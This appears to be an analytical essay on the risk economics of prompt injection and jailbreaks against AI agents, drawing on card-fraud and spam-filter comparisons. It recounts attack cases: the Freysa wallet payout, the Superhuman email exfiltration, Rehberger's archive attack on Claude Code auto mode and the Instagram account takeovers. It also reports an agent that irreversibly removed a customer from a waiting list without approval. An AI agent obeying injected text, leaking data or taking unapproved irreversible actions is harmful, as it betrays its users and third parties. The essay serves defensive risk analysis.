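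Defenders can further reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of approval. An agent could list calendar events without asking, would need a quick confirmation to move a file to a shared folder if untrusted data were involved, and would need stronger approval to send an email or make a payment. They argue that this would reduce user fatigue but don't measure the effect.

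In the earlier example of an agent that asks for approval 50 times a day, the user saw some 10,000 harmless requests for each malicious one. If a policy could settle 48 of the 50 daily requests automatically, that number would fall to about 400. Nearly all the remaining requests would still be harmless, but with only two a day, the user would have time to read them. Each request should also show where the data came from. A user who sees only "Send this email?" has little to judge by, but a note that the address came from a stranger's message would be a reason to check more carefully.

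### When the answer is the harm

Containment does little against most jailbreaks. If someone gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the explanation itself is harmful and goes straight to the attacker. Taking away the model's email and browser doesn't help, because there is no later stage at which to stop the attack.

Brodt and colleagues write that early attacks of this kind had limited security impact because people could generally find the same information elsewhere. That was a fair point about crude bomb instructions from a chatbot, but it is weaker for a model that can solve a problem for which no instructions exist, or correct a user's mistakes along the way.

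Containment works when the jailbreaker wants the agent to act. In November 2024, someone talked Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, into paying out $47,000. A spending limit in the program around the model would have capped the loss regardless of the model's output. A shop can similarly stop its chatbot from granting a 99 percent discount, because the shop controls the checkout.

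A user who jailbreaks a coding agent for help with hacking falls in between. The developer can cut off the agent's internet access so it can't attack anyone from the developer's servers. But the user can copy the code and run it on another computer.

For forbidden text, the closest equivalent to containment is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. A developer can leave some material out of the training data, much as Microsoft blocked macros in emailed documents, and a jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned. This could work even for an open-weight model, whose users control every tool and setting around it. But a capable model may use general chemistry or biology to reconstruct the missing knowledge, and an agent with web access can look it up. Leaving out more material also makes the model less useful to honest chemists and doctors.

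## How much failure each system can tolerate

Some attacks will get past both the filters and the containment. People can tolerate this if such attacks are rare, if each one does little damage, or if someone who can afford it pays for the damage. A missed spam email usually wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time. A leaked mailbox can ruin a small firm, and no payment would make up for a jailbreak that helped someone kill thousands of people.

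### Expected loss in three cases

With the number of attacks written as inputs × base rate, the earlier cost formula becomes

expected loss = (inputs × base rate × miss rate × loss per miss) + (harmless inputs × false positive rate × cost per false positive)

The table applies the formula to one person's spam filter, an agent that reads one person's email and web pages, and a chatbot that a few users ask for help causing mass deaths. Figures marked "assumed" are guesses meant only to illustrate the formula.

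| | Spam filter | Agent with a mailbox | Chatbot and mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs per year | 10,000 (assumed) | 20,000 (assumed) | 100 billion (assumed) |
| Base rate | 45% | 1 in 10,000 (assumed) | 1 in a billion (assumed) |
| Miss rate | 0.1% | 2% | 1% (assumed) |
| Misses per year | 4.5 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Loss per miss | $0.20 (assumed) | $20,000 (assumed) | $10 million (assumed) |
| Loss from misses | $0.90 | $800 | $10 million |
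| False positive rate | 0.05% (assumed) | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| Cost per false positive | $2 (assumed) | $1 (assumed) | $0.10 (assumed) |
| Cost of false positives | $5.50 | $34 | $5 million |
| Expected loss | $6.40 | $834 | $15 million |

The other rates come from earlier figures: Kaspersky's estimate of spam's share of email in 2025, Google's catch rate for Gmail, Gray Swan's result for Claude Opus 5, the false positive rate of the spam filter Rspamd Premium, and the refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifier design. Nobody measured them in exactly these settings, so the totals are only illustrations too.

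For the spam filter, blocking wanted mail is six times as bad as letting spam through, so a provider can sensibly accept a few more missed spam messages to avoid false alarms.

The agent leaks the mailbox about once in 25 years. If it saves its user an hour a week worth $40, it is worth $2,080 a year, so the user still gains overall. But the result depends heavily on what is in the mailbox. A lawyer who holds clients' secrets might lose $2 million from a leak, which raises the expected loss from misses to $80,000 a year. If a determined attacker sends the lawyer one injection a year, rehearsed until it works half the time, the expected loss is $1 million a year.

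Superhuman's AI email assistant had a flaw that allowed this kind of leak. According to Willison, when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it in or before January 2026.

The chatbot's $10 million per miss is based on the assumption that one successful jailbreak in 10,000 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and that the attack does $100 billion of damage. Spread over 100 billion requests, the total expected loss is about 0.015 cents per request, which a developer could easily add to its prices. But the actual losses would be zero in nearly every year and $100 billion about once in 10,000 years.

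### How attempts add up

A low miss rate protects less well against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63 percent in 100 and 95 percent in 300.

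However, the attempts may not be independent. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that one agent in 100 always obeys a certain injection and the others never do. Sending the same text 100 times to one agent would then have only a 1 percent chance of working. But an attacker who sends it once to each of 100 companies would have about a 63 percent chance of reaching at least one vulnerable agent. Attackers can also change the text after each failure, as they did in the adaptive tests, which makes later attempts more likely to work than the first.

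The same arithmetic limits what a defender can conclude from a test in which every attack failed. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Willison describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a secret. Some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. That is an impressive result, but it is compatible with a success rate of one in 2,000, at which an attacker would have an even chance after about 1,400 attempts. (Such an attack would not go unnoticed. The flood of emails led Google to suspend the agent's account.)

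Anthropic reported a similar result for auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts in 72 injection scenarios against three of Anthropic's models, and every attempt failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate of such attacks is probably below 0.4 percent. If attempts in the same scenario tend to fail together, there were effectively only 72 tests, and the upper limit rises to about 4 percent.

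Neither limit applies to kinds of attack the test left out. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80 percent of the time. It got Claude Code to unpack an archive and run a harmless-looking program, which then loaded a malicious file from the archive. Although Willison accepts a reader's objection that this isn't a classic injection, because the model never followed a hidden instruction, the attacker's code still ran on the user's computer.

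### A thousand false alarms for each injection

Defenders who want fewer misses can make a detector more sensitive, but false alarms soon become the larger problem. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 11,700 pages in a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one in 100,000. (The earlier figure of one in 124,000 counted only the pages from Common Crawl.) Suppose a detector catches every one of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pages. Then

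false alarms per real injection = (1% × 1.2 billion) / 11,700 ≈ 1,000

A person who spent a minute checking each alarm would take 17 hours to find one injection. If only the 170 or so injections that tried to steal data or run a harmful command matter, the detector raises about 70,000 false alarms for each one. Even if injections of all kinds count, the detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be correct.

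Whether a detector is still useful depends on what happens after an alarm. An agent that reads 200 pages a day would get about two false alarms a day and meet a real injection about once every 500 days. Users will turn the detector off if each alarm ends the task, but false alarms disrupt very little if they only make the agent skip the page or ask before its next payment. A developer can therefore use a sensitive detector if its alarms lead to a mild response.

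### Why people tolerate card fraud

Payment cards show that an industry can tolerate large losses for decades. The Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) puts worldwide losses in 2024 at $33.41 billion on $51.92 trillion of card payments and withdrawals. That is 6.43 cents per $100, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The figures imply a rate of about 10 cents in the United States and 5 cents elsewhere. In Australia, AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* gives a rate equal to 7.18 cents per $100 for the 2025 financial year, down from 7.76 cents. British losses have changed little, at £620.6 million in 2019 and £594.9 million in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026).

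Four arrangements make these losses bearable. A bank can reverse a disputed card payment. Laws and contracts determine in advance who bears the loss. In the United States, for example, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized charges. Banks set spending limits and block unusual purchases, so a thief can rarely take everything. Fees on billions of legitimate payments cover the losses from fraudulent ones.

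The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports on debit cards from American banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Fraud cost all parties a combined 17.6 cents per $100 of purchases in 2023. The banks bore 28.3 percent of that, or a little over 2 cents on an average purchase of about $46. The bank typically collects a fee of 22 to 24 cents on such a purchase, so it can cover its share of the fraud and keep most of the fee.

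Merchants bore 49.9 percent of debit card fraud losses. Cardholders bore 21.8 percent, up from less than 2 percent in 2011. The fraud rate more than doubled over the same period, from 7.8 cents per $100. The Kansas City Fed also found that fraud rates rose on the largest debit networks between 2015 and 2021, both in shops and online. People kept using debit cards, which suggests that they tolerate even a growing loss if it is a small part of each payment and someone else bears most of it.

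These arrangements work less well when a criminal tricks the customer into making the payment. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that fraud took only about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area in 2024. But customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers, mainly because scammers had persuaded them to send the money themselves. Strong authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, stops a thief who has stolen a card number but does much less when the real customer enters the code.

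### Who pays for a hijacked agent

A hijacked agent is more like a tricked customer than a stolen card, because it has the user's permission to act, logs in correctly, and sends the money or data itself. The table compares the protections for card payments with what is available for agents.

| Protection | When an agent spends money | When an agent leaks data |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Possible by card, harder by bank transfer, almost impossible in cryptocurrency | Impossible |
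| Liability rules | Exist, but lawmakers wrote them for human payers | Privacy law in some countries, and contracts |
| Limits | Spending caps and restricted payment credentials | Blocks on outgoing data |
| Insurance | Card fees already cover some losses | Some business policies, with few past losses to base prices on |

Spending limits are the most advanced of these. PYMNTS's *Fraud Costs Financial Institutions More Than Money* (2026) describes payment tokens, which stand in for a card number. A bank can use one to let a shopping agent buy groceries without giving the agent the card number. An injection might still get the agent to buy the wrong groceries, but it can't get the agent to reveal the card number, because the agent doesn't have it.

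Liability is much less settled. American debit card rules protect customers against unauthorized transfers, but they generally exclude transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. An agent isn't a person, so it isn't clear how this exclusion applies. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Regulators writing a similar rule for hijacked agents would have to decide what share the agent's developer pays, since the bank may have had no way to notice the injection.

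The industry expects the question to matter soon. The Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* names agents that buy things on a cardholder's behalf as a new factor in card fraud.

For now, the user or the company running the agent usually pays for losses that don't involve ordinary card purchases. AI developers' standard terms generally limit how much a customer can recover from the developer. A business might buy insurance, but in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

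An agent's failure can also harm people who never chose to use it. In June 2026, Willison reported that attackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. This was hardly an injection, since the attackers simply asked for the change and the bot had the power to make it.

Companies may struggle to work out who was at fault, even among themselves. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain) published joint guidance on agents. The agencies describe a case in which several agents together wrongly approve a payment. Because each agent made part of the decision and the records are scattered, it is hard to tell which component caused the error. If an attacker misuses a trusted agent, its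 logs can also look legitimate. The agencies advise organizations to set out in their own policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. For card payments, the network's rules settle most of this in advance.

### Injection as a permanent risk

OpenAI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the Five Eyes agencies all expect prompt injection to remain possible, but they draw different conclusions about how people should use agents.

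OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It thinks an agent can still become trustworthy if attacks keep getting harder and more expensive to find. It wants users to trust its browser agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. That is a high standard for a system that an attacker might tell to "drain someone's bank account" (Fortune, 2025).

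OpenAI also leaves part of the work to users, advising them to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task allows it, check confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions. An injection can more easily misdirect an agent told to review all emails and take whatever action is needed than one asked to find a single invoice. The advice is sensible, but users who follow it lose some of the convenience they wanted from an agent.

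David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, starts from an older problem called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program (the deputy) into using privileges on their behalf that they don't have themselves. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so a firm that uses one has to limit how often the model gets confused and how much harm results. If the firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

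David C also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't search the user's files.

David C bases his call for urgency on the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took about a decade of breaches before better defaults made the attacks rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches now that companies are adding language models to most of their software, and this time there may be no equally complete fix to end it.

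The Five Eyes agencies are the most cautious. They recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never giving them broad access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed at all before automating it. Organizations should classify an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and require a person's approval for those that are high-impact or hard to undo. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because whatever leads an agent to choose a wrong action could also lead it to decide that the action doesn't need approval.

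In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an incident that shows why reversibility deserves its own place in that list. Without any attacker involved, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. A limit on irreversible actions protects against an agent's own mistakes as well as injections, so it is worth more than the risk of attack alone would suggest.

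Taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out most email assistants, because almost any mailbox contains sensitive data. OpenAI accepts such uses and tries to make the attacks rarer. The agencies' stricter limit makes sense for the governments and critical infrastructure they write for, where a leak can do far more harm than the time saved by an assistant is worth. For a person whose mailbox holds mostly newsletters, the expected loss may be low enough to justify OpenAI's approach.

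### Whether 99 percent is a failing grade

Willison (2025) uses parameterized SQL queries to rebut a common defense of imperfect protection against prompt injection, which is that no security measure works every time. When programmers use these queries correctly, they stop SQL injection completely. If a programmer makes a mistake and someone reports it, fixing it restores complete protection. Willison argues that if the method had stopped only 99 percent of attacks, nothing that depends on SQL databases would be safe.

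The Economist took the opposite side in an article that Willison (2025) discusses in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*. Victorian engineers couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron, so they built bridges stronger than necessary and added redundant parts. The Economist recommends that AI developers do the same instead of treating every failure as a bug that more training will remove. Willison mostly agrees with the comparison to engineering but thinks it fails for security, because an attacker, unlike a flaw in iron, will look for the 1 percent of attacks that get through.

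Anthropic's study of auto mode shows why this distinction matters. The company recruited 1,053 paid developers and, during each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. That is a great improvement against accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because accidents don't become more frequent when the defense gets better. But an attacker can study the 11 percent that auto mode would have allowed. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than making people approve everything, but prefers to run coding agents in a sandbox.

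Willison's rule is too strict for some attacks. A thief who guesses a four-digit PIN at random has a one in 10,000 chance per attempt, and could well succeed if allowed to guess all day. Banks accept this risk because the card locks after a few wrong guesses and has a withdrawal limit. An imperfect defense can be good enough if attackers get few attempts and each success gains them little. Spam filters don't limit attempts, but they still work because each success gains the spammer so little.

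Injection defenses often meet neither condition, because attackers can test attacks in private and a single success may expose a whole mailbox. Willison therefore recommends removing at least one part of the "lethal trifecta", which closely matches the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The easiest part to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out.

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for many ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits the outgoing network requests that could carry stolen data. A prompt injection can still reach the model and distort its answer, but no model decides whether a request may go out. Simon Willison welcomed the mode, but also took it as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful and is meant for people at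 higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle.

OpenAI now offers everyone a mostly reliable defense, and offers the users who would lose the most a strict block on one kind of harm. This division is reasonable if users choose correctly, but a small accounting firm may not consider itself high-risk until someone has stolen its clients' tax records.

### Averages and catastrophes

Expected loss is a good guide for a card company because the company has millions of small, mostly unrelated losses. A bad week in one city hardly changes the yearly total, so the company can predict its losses and set its fees to match.

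Agents could produce the same average loss in a much more dangerous pattern. Suppose 10,000 firms use agents and each has a 4 percent chance per year of a serious leak. If the leaks are unrelated, there will be about 400 a year, and rarely fewer than 340 or more than 460, so an insurer that can pay for 600 is safe. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and leaks happen only when someone discovers an injection that works on every copy. All 10,000 firms then suffer a leak in one year out of 25, with no leaks in the other years. The average is still 400 a year, but the insurer goes bankrupt when the leaks occur, and most of the firms get nothing.

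Even without a shared flaw, a single loss could bankrupt a firm before its losses average out. In the earlier example, a lawyer who would lose $2 million if a mailbox leaked had an expected loss of $80,000 a year. A large law firm could absorb a $2 million loss. A lawyer with $300,000 in savings could not, even though the savings would cover several years of expected losses. As with ransomware, the size of the largest loss matters more to such a victim than the average.

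A record without disasters is also weak evidence that a rare one won't happen. A disaster that occurs once in 50 years on average has a 90 percent chance of not occurring in any given five-year period. Rehberger, whose essay Willison discusses, applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance to this situation. An organization ignores a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and ignoring the rule becomes normal. Many people partly blame this habit for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger sees AI companies giving agents more freedom because earlier risks turned out well, and thinks they confuse the absence of successful attacks with good security. Willison predicted that coding agents would have a disaster of this kind in 2026, and wrote in August that he would love to be wrong.

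For mass harm, even a correct average loss would be a poor basis for a decision. Nobody can reverse the deaths, and a developer can't pay $100 billion it doesn't have, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst cases. The average is also mostly guesswork. If one successful jailbreak in 100 led to a catastrophe instead of one in 10,000, the chatbot's expected loss from misses would rise from $10 million to $1 billion a year. No test can show which rate is correct before a catastrophe happens.

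This reasoning is fairer if it counts only the harm that the model adds beyond what the attacker could do with a textbook or an open-weight model. For most chemistry questions, that added harm is close to zero. Without this limit, the reasoning could forbid almost everything, because any useful answer about chemistry might, with some tiny probability, help a murderer, and a large enough imagined disaster can outweigh any benefit.

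For the few requests where it isn't, a developer can first set a limit on the chance of catastrophe, then reduce ordinary costs only within that limit. Aviation regulators similarly require that a failure that could destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such a rate for a valve from years of tests, but a developer has no comparable data on people who are trying to cause a catastrophe and will change their methods when a defense works. The developer therefore needs a wide margin and should accept many more false alarms for these requests than for spam. In the example, doubling the refusals would cost another $5 million a year, which is worthwhile if it halves the chance of a catastrophe.

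If a chatbot helped someone start a pandemic, most of the people harmed wouldn't be the developer's customers, so they couldn't avoid the risk by switching providers, as card users can by switching banks.
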